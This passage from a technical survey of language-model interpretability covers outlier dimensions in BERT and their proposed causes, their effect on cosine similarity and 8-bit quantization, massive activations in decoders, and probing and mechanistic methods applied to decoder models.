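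In a more direct test of the input layer of uncased BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues set the relevant weights of all the input vectors to zero, including those for position, along with the LayerNorm weights that follow. The outliers remained in the later layers, so the trained model can produce them without relying on the position vectors, although position might still have caused them to start forming during training.

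### Common words

Puccetti and colleagues proposed that word frequency causes the outliers. They ran Wikipedia text through uncased BERT-base and compared the size of each outlier value with how often its token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than for random coordinates. The overall trend held when they left out the CLS and SEP tokens.

Frequency explains the importance of outlier 381 much better than that of outlier 308. For 381, the correlation with frequency without CLS and SEP was highest in layers 4 to 6, where switching it off also did the most harm. For 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers and faded later, but switching it off did the most harm in layers 10 and 11. RoBERTa-base also has one outlier of each kind.

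Puccetti and colleagues also linked the outliers to attention. In layer 10 of BERT-base, many heads show a "vertical" pattern in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens, often SEP or punctuation. This pattern disappeared when the researchers switched off the outliers. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large outlier values also tended to receive more attention. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that this link may explain why removing the outliers damages BERT's performance.

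To test whether frequency causes the outliers, researchers trained three versions of BERT-medium, a smaller model, on differently prepared text. The first text had a SEP after every sentence. The second had one SEP per 256 tokens, which made SEP about ten times rarer. The third kept the SEP after every sentence but replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows each model's accuracy on MNLI before and after the researchers switched off its most damaging coordinate.

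| Training text | Full model | Worst coordinate off | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| One SEP per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Common tokens often replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

The last row supports the frequency explanation, since a flatter distribution of tokens left the model with no very damaging outlier. But the replacements also corrupted the sentences and produced a weaker model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the difference. The second row is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If outliers came from the high frequency of SEP, making it rarer should have weakened them, but the worst one became more than twice as damaging. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

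Evidence from other kinds of data is also mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in transformers trained on proteins or audio, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. They found two in a transformer trained on images. Switching off both lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 types of object. Images aren't made of words, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

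### Heads that need to do nothing

The third explanation came from engineers who wanted to run BERT with less precise numbers, which extreme values make harder. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found that the extreme values in BERT's later layers tended to occur at SEP and seemed to lead heads in the next layer to attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues had already proposed that a head attends to SEP when its usual function doesn't apply.

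Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, built on this and proposed an account of how the outliers arise. They fine-tuned uncased BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these values occurred at SEP, full stops and commas. In the attention head they examined most closely, these tokens received most of the attention but had value vectors close to zero, so the head changed the hidden states very little.

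A head that should leave a token unchanged has to give almost all its attention to such uninformative tokens. The difficulty is that attention weights come from exponentials and never reach exactly zero. Suppose a text has nine tokens, and a head's score for SEP is higher than its score for each of the other eight by *d*. The share of attention that still goes to the other eight is

8 / (exp(d) + 8)

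The unwanted share is 5.1% when *d* is 5 and 0.04% when *d* is 10. Training can always reduce it a little more by increasing *d*.

The scores depend on hidden states that have passed through LayerNorm, which limits how extreme a coordinate can be. Suppose one of the 768 coordinates is V, and the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. LayerNorm reduces a V of 10 to about 9.4 and a V of 100 to about 26.7, and its output can never exceed 27.7. The feed-forward step therefore has to produce a much larger value before LayerNorm to get a slightly larger one after it. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, this is why the outliers keep growing as training continues.

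This account makes a testable prediction. If a head had an easier way to do nothing, the network would not need extreme values. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes to attention, training BERT-base from scratch with each. The first, clipped softmax, replaces each attention weight *p* with

max(0, (1 + c) p − c)

where c is a small positive number. With c = 0.025, any weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero. The second change, gated attention, gives each head a small extra network that can turn down its output for any token. The table shows the perplexity on masked words and the average size of the largest number in the attention layers' outputs.

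| Attention | Perplexity | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.49 | 735 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 |

Both changes removed most of the extreme values without making BERT worse at predicting words. Bondarenko and colleagues also tried a clipped softmax that allows attention weights of exactly one but not exactly zero. The largest value was still 741, which supports their claim that the lack of exact zeros causes the extreme values.

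This is better causal evidence than the retraining experiments on position and frequency, because the altered models still worked well. They also had position vectors and learned from text with ordinary word frequencies, so neither is enough to produce large outliers in a model that has another way to leave hidden states unchanged. Clipped softmax is less reliable outside BERT. In OPT, a decoder, it shrank the largest values but made extremes dominate the overall distribution even more, which Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain. Gated attention worked on both BERT and OPT.

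### Why the papers name different coordinates

The papers disagree about which coordinates are the outliers, partly because they examined different models and partly because they measured different things.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | LayerNorm weights | 308, 381 |
| BERT-base, uncased, fine-tuned on MNLI | feed-forward outputs in layers 10 and 11 | mostly 180 and 720; also 123, 225, 308, 381 and 526 |
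| "BERT-base" | hidden states | 557 |
| RoBERTa-base | hidden states | 77, 588 |
| RoBERTa-base | LayerNorm weights | 77, 588 |
| BERT-base, a retrained copy from the MultiBERTs | LayerNorm weights | 218, 674 |

The RoBERTa results show that hidden states and LayerNorm weights can identify the same coordinates, so the choice of measurement is unlikely to explain why Luo and colleagues found coordinate 557 in BERT. More likely, they used a different trained model. They call theirs only "BERT-base", which could also mean the cased version that Google trained separately. Kovaleva and colleagues did not list 557 among their candidates for the uncased model.

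The index of an outlier dimension has no meaning in itself. Kovaleva and colleagues found that even the copies of BERT-base distributed by Google and Hugging Face have outliers in different dimensions and with different signs. When Luo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, its main outlier moved from dimension 588 to dimension 81, which they attributed to the random starting weights.

Bondarenko and colleagues started from the same uncased model as Kovaleva and colleagues, but their list is longer because they used a different selection method. They measured values before the final LayerNorm and counted any very large value, even if it occurred at only a few tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues selected dimensions whose LayerNorm weights were unusual in many layers. Both lists include dimensions 308 and 381, but most of the extreme values before LayerNorm are in dimensions 180 and 720.

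### How far the explanations fit together

The three explanations are partly compatible because they point to many of the same tokens. SEP, full stops and commas are very common and carry little information, so they suit idle heads, and CLS always comes first. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the extreme dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa and two other models respond especially strongly to full stops, to the first position, or to both. They called for a single account covering position, frequency and LayerNorm. Puccetti and colleagues thought position vectors and LayerNorm weights might both play a role, since the layer where removal does the most harm differs between the two outliers in each model.

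Idle attention explains several results that are hard to reconcile with the other explanations. A head needs only one uninformative token in each text, so making SEP ten times rarer would not necessarily weaken the outliers. Images also contain uninformative parts. In a transformer trained on images, Bondarenko and colleagues found outliers mostly at background patches, which received most of the attention in the next layer. However, the absence of outliers in the protein and audio models is a problem for this explanation, because those models use the same kind of attention.

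This explanation also doesn't fully account for the outliers that Kovaleva and colleagues described. Nearly all the extreme values that Bondarenko and colleagues counted occur at separators and punctuation, whereas dimensions 308 and 381 are abnormal for up to 95% of tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues' measurements of how large the values were in their altered models also don't show whether a few coordinates with unusual LayerNorm weights remain, or whether switching them off would still do damage.

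Research on newer models suggests that "massive activations" and outlier dimensions are separate phenomena. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. Massive activations occur only at particular tokens, and other researchers have linked them to idle attention heads, while outlier dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. The paper studies outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 dimensions were outliers. Setting them to zero lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

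Without the outliers, Pythia predicted common words less often and used a wider range of words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers and set all other dimensions to zero, the model predicted *the* for about 30% of the texts. They concluded that in most of these models, the outliers make common words more likely, a sensible default when a few words make up much of any text. In two of the eight models, OPT and Gemma, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

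Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often when they removed the outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model or from how each team defined an outlier. It may also come from where the outliers were removed. Puccetti and colleagues switched them off in every layer, which also disrupts attention, and a model that can no longer use the context well may predict common words instead. Removing the outliers from BERT's last layer alone would help to separate their direct effect on word prediction from their effect on attention.

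## How extreme dimensions distort similarity scores and low-precision arithmetic

Outlier dimensions cause trouble for anyone who compares hidden states directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Its formula is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors (1, 0, 50) and (0, 1, 50) have a cosine similarity of 2500/2501, or about 0.9996, all of which comes from the third coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors are perpendicular and their similarity is 0.

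### One coordinate, most of the score

Timkey and van Schijndel call coordinates that dominate similarity scores "rogue dimensions". They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the similarity score. For each model, the table shows the layer where random tokens were most similar. XLNet is another transformer from 2019, and all four models have 768 dimensions.

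| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In BERT, the top dimension accounts for 16% of the average similarity at the input, 54% at layer 1 and at least 67% in every later layer. In two sets of static word vectors, no dimension accounted for more than 10.5%.

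A dimension that contributes a large share of the similarity score would do little harm if its value were nearly the same for every token, because it would raise all the scores by a similar amount. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top dimension and checked how well the new scores predicted the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the other 767 dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original scores, so ranking word pairs by cosine similarity in that layer mostly meant ranking them by one dimension.

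Euclidean distance is less vulnerable, because subtracting one vector from another cancels any constant they share. The vectors (1, 0, 50) and (0, 1, 50) are √2 apart with or without the third coordinate. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed BERT's most variable dimension, the remaining dimensions explained at least 92% of the variation in distances in all layers except 10 (76%) and 11 (43%).

### Findings that depended on the rogue dimensions

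In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors of random words in BERT and GPT-2 are surprisingly similar, as if they all lay in a narrow cone. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five dimensions that contributed most to this similarity, the average similarity did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of the four models. BERT's vectors do lean in a common direction, but that direction lies close to a single axis and reveals little about the rest of the space. Ethayarajh had also found that in the upper layers, a word's vectors in different sentences can be barely more similar than those of random words. Without the five dimensions, they remained clearly similar in every layer.

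A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a large text and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the first two coordinates in the example have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the third has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. The vectors become (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and their similarity drops from 0.9996 to −1.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this correction on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the models' scores with the ratings. Standardising improved the agreement in almost every layer, except in the early layers of BERT. The upper layers then matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. This showed that the upper layers keep information about word meaning that earlier researchers, relying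 on raw similarities distorted by the rogue dimensions, had concluded was lost. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary widely.

The same problem could affect the fine-tuning results of Merchant and colleagues, whom Timkey and van Schijndel list among the users of such measures. Merchant and colleagues found that training on MNLI hardly changed the similarities between tokens in layer 11, but this might reflect little more than one unchanged coordinate.

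Linear probes are better protected than cosine similarity because they learn a weight for each coordinate and a constant term. If a coordinate is always close to 50, the constant can cancel its effect. If it varies for reasons unrelated to the labels, training can push its weight towards zero. In the structural probe, subtracting one vector from another cancels a constant, and the matrix can ignore a coordinate. But when training penalises large weights, a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the result, so a probe may favour an outlier that carries even a little information about the labels.

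### Whether the dominant dimensions matter to the model

Similarity scores dominated by one dimension could still describe a model fairly if the model relied mainly on that dimension. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. This mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

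This experiment probably understates the importance of the outliers, since switching them off in every layer of BERT does far more damage than switching them off in only the last. But it shows that a dimension's share of a layer's similarity scores is a poor indicator of its effect on the predictions made from that layer.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that outlier dimensions can carry useful information after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then classified each text by whether its value in the highest-variance dimension was above or below a threshold. The table compares the accuracy of this rule with that of the full model on two tasks, in per cent. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

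| Model | Film reviews (SST-2), full model | One dimension | QNLI, full model | One dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| ALBERT (a smaller BERT variant) | 91.9 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| BERT | 91.9 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.4 | 63.9 | 92.8 | 59.7 |

For BERT, the dimension with the highest variance was a poor substitute for the full model, but on QNLI the dimension with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.56% of the full model's accuracy. This result shows that the answer can be decoded from one dimension, which is a weaker claim than Rudman and colleagues' conclusion that a single outlier dimension can drive a model's decisions. Fine-tuning may spread the same answer over many dimensions, and they didn't test whether the model's classifier relies on this one.

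### Rounding with one shared scale

Engineers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32 to save memory and computing time. The simplest method divides the range of a whole table of numbers into equal steps:

rounded value = round(127 × x / largest absolute value)

If the largest value is 60, each step is 60/127, or about 0.47, and every value smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero. The table shows what happens to three ordinary values with and without such an outlier.

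| Original value | After rounding, largest value 60 | After rounding, largest value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |

Bondarenko and colleagues measured how 8-bit rounding affects BERT-base fine-tuned on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Rounding both the weights and the activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) lowered the average score from 83.06 to 71.03. Rounding only the weights did not lower the score (83.23), while rounding only the activations lowered it to 70.25. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 50.3%, but the score on film reviews fell by less than a point.

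The worst loss came from the sum that follows the feed-forward step, where the step's output has a far wider range than its input. In a separate test on MNLI with all weights at full precision, exempting that sum from rounding raised accuracy from 42.7% to 82.6%. Bondarenko and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Keeping 22% of the sets of activations in 16 bits brought the average score back to 82.43.
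- Giving groups of coordinates their own scales brought it to 82.45.
- Simulating the rounding during fine-tuning, so that the network could adapt to it, brought it to 83.26.

The second remedy uses groups because a separate scale for every coordinate is slow. A chip can add all the products as whole numbers and rescale once at the end if they share one scale, but with 768 scales it has to rescale each product before adding it. Bondarenko and colleagues used six groups and sorted the coordinates by range, which put the outliers together. Sorting matters most when there are few groups. With three groups, sorting raised accuracy on QNLI from 80.7% to 91.1%, close to the original 91.6%.

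### Larger models

In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues studied the same problem in decoders. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. As model size grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. At 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions.

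Nearly every token has a large value in the outlier dimensions, so giving each token its own scale does not solve the problem. LLM.int8() therefore multiplies the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, then adds the results. Suppose a hidden state is (0.4, 0.2, 60) and the weights are (1, 2, 0.1), so the exact answer is 6.8. Rounding the hidden state to 8 bits with one shared scale gives 6.47, while keeping the third coordinate in 16 bits gives 6.80.

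The next table gives perplexity on web text, where lower is better. The middle columns show results with 8 bits for everything, using either one scale per matrix or separate scales for each token and each column of weights.

| Parameters | 32 bits | One scale | Separate scales | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
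| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

The method cuts the memory a 16-bit model needs by about half, and Dettmers and colleagues used it on models with up to 175 billion parameters without losing accuracy. It can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

*LLM.int8()* describes the spread of outliers as a sudden shift with model size, but the spread looked gradual when plotted against perplexity. Size can't be the whole cause, because the paper's smallest model also improved greatly once the method handled large values separately, and BERT-base, which is smaller still, has outliers too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier findings that outliers depend on how developers train a model. In one case, a 1.4-billion-parameter model avoided the usual outliers with a different optimiser, the algorithm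 that updates the weights. Bondarenko and colleagues later modified BERT's attention, which also made rounding much less harmful.

### Massive activations

Some values in decoders are far larger than the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues counted. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and defined them as values above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in their hidden state. In a short text, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has at most four among about 40,000 values. They lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

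Sun and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them in the layer where they first appear. In the 13-billion-parameter version, setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average over many texts left it at 4.88. The model depends on the values, but their small variations between texts hardly matter, so they work like a constant that the network adds to every computation. Setting BERT's outliers to zero, as Kovaleva and colleagues did, can't show whether BERT depends on information in those dimensions or only on a constant.

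The closest match in BERT to these massive activations is probably the extreme feed-forward outputs at SEP and punctuation, rather than dimensions 308 and 381. When Sun and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that it could attend to instead of a token, the massive activations disappeared and the model performed as well as before. Bondarenko and colleagues got a similar result in BERT when they made it easier for heads to leave a token's representation unchanged.

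Massive activations and outlier dimensions can overlap, however, depending on how outliers are defined. Sun and colleagues found no overlap in Llama 2 using Dettmers and colleagues' definition. But dimension 2100 of the 13-billion-parameter version contains massive activations and has an extreme weight in the normalisation step, which is the sign Kovaleva and colleagues used to identify outliers in BERT.

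One difference between BERT and most newer decoders is where they normalise. BERT applies LayerNorm to the hidden state after every addition, which repeatedly limits large values. The newer decoders normalise only the copy of the hidden state that enters each step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the consequences in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps add the huge values, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and late steps cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Over 98% of the tokens in each vocabulary produced the huge values when placed first in a text. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so it is processed in much the same way in every text, whereas BERT's CLS token can attend to the whole text.

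They also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The table's third column measures how common attention sinks are. These are tokens, such as SEP in BERT, that attract much of the attention regardless of what they mean.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Attention sinks | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
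| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, set by the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The gates removed most of the attention sinks and the extreme values together, as the idle-head explanation of BERT's outliers predicts. The changes to normalisation shrank the extreme values but left the sinks in place, so a head can attend mainly to an uninformative token without extreme values.

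*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent models. The largest values ranged from about 120 in a small Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in a Gemma 3 model. Models with larger maxima tended to have larger 8-bit rounding errors. Model size was again a poor predictor of the maximum. Models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks had maxima 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size.

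The measurement problem also persists in some newer models. Li and Subramani found that in models with very large values in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variation between hidden states. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it took hundreds of directions, and the largest value they measured was only 30 to 40. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in that model at the first token, so whether researchers see the problem may depend on which tokens they choose.

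## How the methods passed to decoder language models

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, many researchers moved from BERT to decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. Most of BERTology's methods work on decoders with little change, because decoders also have hidden states, attention heads and feed-forward steps. Scoring a sentence is simpler with a decoder, because researchers don't have to mask the words one at a time. Researchers' goals changed more than their methods did. More of them wanted to explain how a model computes its output, which takes more than finding out what its hidden states contain.

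### What 337 studies found

Graichen and colleagues searched for every study of syntax in encoders and decoders up to July 2025. They found 636 candidates, kept 337 articles and recorded 3,074 results. The number of studies per year peaked in 2022. Of the articles, 59% tested only bidirectional models such as BERT, 28% tested only decoders, and 13% compared the two. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%, so much of what researchers say about syntax in transformers is based on one design.

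Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the rest had mixed results or failed. They caution that researchers publish positive findings more often than negative ones, which may inflate this share. They also note that models do better on agreement than on phenomena that involve meaning, such as quantifiers, while probing studies succeed about equally often on both. They take this as a further sign that a successful probe is a poor measure of how well a model handles grammar. But they recorded only whether each study succeeded, not how high the probe scored, and this measure may be too coarse to reveal a difference between the two kinds of phenomena.

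The evidence is also mostly about English, which appears in 91% of the articles and is the only language in 69%. Across 113 languages, accuracy rose by roughly 7 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much text and software exists for a language, so results for English are likely to be better than those for most other languages.

The number of studies probing bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues connect the drop with Belinkov's critique of probing, published in a journal in 2022. Researchers were also turning to decoders at the time, so the critique may explain only part of the drop. Probing continued. Even among the 140 studies that Graichen and colleagues class as mechanistic, probes and behavioural tests are the two most common methods.

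Interventions are still rare, and only 19% of studies used them. In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà intervened on Gemma 2B, a small decoder from Google. When they pushed the model's activations for Spanish sentences toward its activations for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. This resembles how Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's hidden states.

### Reverse-engineering a model

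Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer reconstructs readable code from a compiled program. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 for work on image models. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how people doing this work turned to language models in 2021 without engaging the researchers who already studied those models. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research and worried that AI might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers, who published at computational linguistics conferences, complained that the newcomers were reinventing probing.

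Saphra and Wiegreffe both worked on attention in earlier language models, so theirs is an account from the older community. The overlap in methods is nevertheless easy to see:

| Object of study | Earlier work on language models | Mechanistic work on decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | heads that follow one grammatical relation | heads that work together across layers |
| Neurons | neurons linked to sentiment or syntax | circuits, which are groups of components that reproduce the model's behaviour on one task |
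| Directions in the hidden state | linear probes, deletion of a property | linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders |
| States at intermediate layers | a trained probe for each layer | the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to them |

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to change the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no labels, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the old objections to probing also apply to it, including the lack of evidence that the language model uses the directions the autoencoder finds.

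Mechanistic research, in its narrow technical sense, must identify causes inside the model, so an accurate probe or a suggestive attention map is not enough. A well-known example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose a text contains the word *flightless*, split into *flight* and *less*, and the decoder later reaches *flight* a second time. In an earlier layer, one head has passed information from each token to the next, so the hidden state of *less* records that *flight* came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second *flight* uses this record to attend to *less* and make it the likely next token. Studies of BERT had mostly described predictable heads one at a time, whereas this explanation depends on how two heads interact.

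Some researchers use a stricter definition of "mechanistic", which requires a complete causal path from input to output. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the induction-head account would not meet it, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern. In practice, many papers call any inspection of a model's internals mechanistic, and few mention causality. Interventions were also in use before the newcomers arrived. One example is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues used it on neural networks in 2020, although a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credits it to a 2022 paper.

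Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as Hupkes and colleagues did in 2017 with their two hypotheses about arithmetic.

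### A probe for good and bad sentences

A decoder's probabilities work well for comparing two nearly identical sentences, but they are a poor guide to grammar in general because a common mistake can be more probable than a correct but unusual sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hidden states distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more reliably than the probabilities do.

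Researchers took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and old books, leaving out those too short to alter. They damaged each sentence by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions using the hidden state of the last token, because a decoder has read the whole sentence only at that point. The test sentences came from collections assembled by linguists and contained much subtler errors, so a good score required the probe to generalise well beyond its training data.

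Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on minimal pairs. They also compared good and bad sentences from across the whole collection, measuring how often the good one scored higher. Suppose the good sentences in two pairs score −4 and −8, and their bad partners score −5 and −9. Each good sentence outscores its partner, so accuracy on the pairs is 100%. But the good sentence at −8 scores below the bad one at −5, so the good sentence scores higher in only three of the four possible comparisons, or 75%.

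The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in per cent, for two of the six decoders. Guessing would score 50%. The probe's advantage was generally largest with Gemma 2 and smallest with OLMo 3.

| Test | Gemma 2 (9 billion), probability | Gemma 2, probe | OLMo 3 (7 billion), probability | OLMo 3, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs | 75 | 88 | 79–80 | 80–81 |
| BLiMP, any two sentences | 58 | 79 | 61–62 | 71–72 |
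| CoLA, any two sentences | 62–65 | 79–81 | 68–70 | 74–76 |
| SyntaxGym, any two sentences | 49–54 | 67–71 | 52–56 | 55–60 |

In all six models, probability was still better than the probe at choosing between *themselves* and *itself* and at judging sentences with omitted words. The probe trained on English did better than probability on most tests in six other languages, but not on Dutch minimal pairs.

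The probe seems to respond to something closer to grammar than to likelihood. It did worse than probability at ranking *The actor won the award* above *The actor won the battle*, where both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible. Its scores on BLiMP also correlated only weakly with the models' probabilities (0.23 to 0.31).

The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the probabilities were used without any such training. Probabilities also reflect meaning and topic, so they couldn't be a pure measure of grammar even in a model with perfect knowledge of it. Wang and colleagues did not alter the hidden states along the probe's direction, so their result shows that grammaticality can be read from those states, but not that decoder models use this information to predict words.

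### Testing a theory of syntax with structural probes

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) returned to the structural probe to find out whether decoders represent anything like the phases of Noam Chomsky's minimalist syntax. A phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar closes off once it is complete. Universal Dependencies doesn't mark phases, so a probe trained on its trees isn't trained to detect them.

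Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question in which the tree distance between the lower verb and its subject is always one link:

| Question | Words compared | Steps apart | Expected probe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him, eat | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat | 2 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | he, ate | 1 | shorter |

In their analysis, a phase boundary separates *him* from *eat* in the second question. The third question also has such a boundary, but *he* and *ate* share a complete clause, which is itself a phase and should draw them together.

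They trained probes on every layer of 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters and applied them to 1,000 sets of questions. Both expected changes appeared in all 13 models, at a majority of layers. The changes were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 against a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word *to* could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The choice of main verb doesn't explain the difference either, because *What did she expect he ate?* also gave a shorter distance than *What did she expect him to eat?*

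Another possible cause is that the form of *he* marks it as a subject and *ate* has a tense, which could link the two words even if the model doesn't represent phases. Chen and Chin addressed this with activation patching, for example by replacing the hidden state of *expect* with that of *think* while leaving the words of the question unchanged. If the model represents phases, this swap should move *him* and *eat* closer together and *what* and *him* further apart, and the opposite swap should reverse both effects. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping verbs of the same type had no consistent effect.

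The pattern of distances is better established than the explanation. Phase theory describes which operations a grammar allows and does not cover vectors, so Chen and Chin had to assume that words in a shared phase lie closer together. The third question fits only if this effect is stronger than that of the boundary. Chen and Chin present phases as one possible account. They measured the effect of patching with the probe itself, so the result shows that the main verb's state influences later hidden states, but not whether the model's word choices depend on this structure. They leave that question open, citing the weak link that Agarwal and colleagues found between probe scores and behaviour.

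### Single neurons, then and now

A neuron usually means one of the numbers in the middle of the feed-forward step. Each layer of BERT-base has 3,072 of them per token. Some researchers also use the word for a coordinate of the hidden state, as Wang and colleagues do. They report that a grammaticality probe worked well on BLiMP using about ten coordinates chosen from all the layers of a decoder. Random sets of coordinates did worse but still better than chance, so the information is spread widely, with some coordinates carrying more of it than others.

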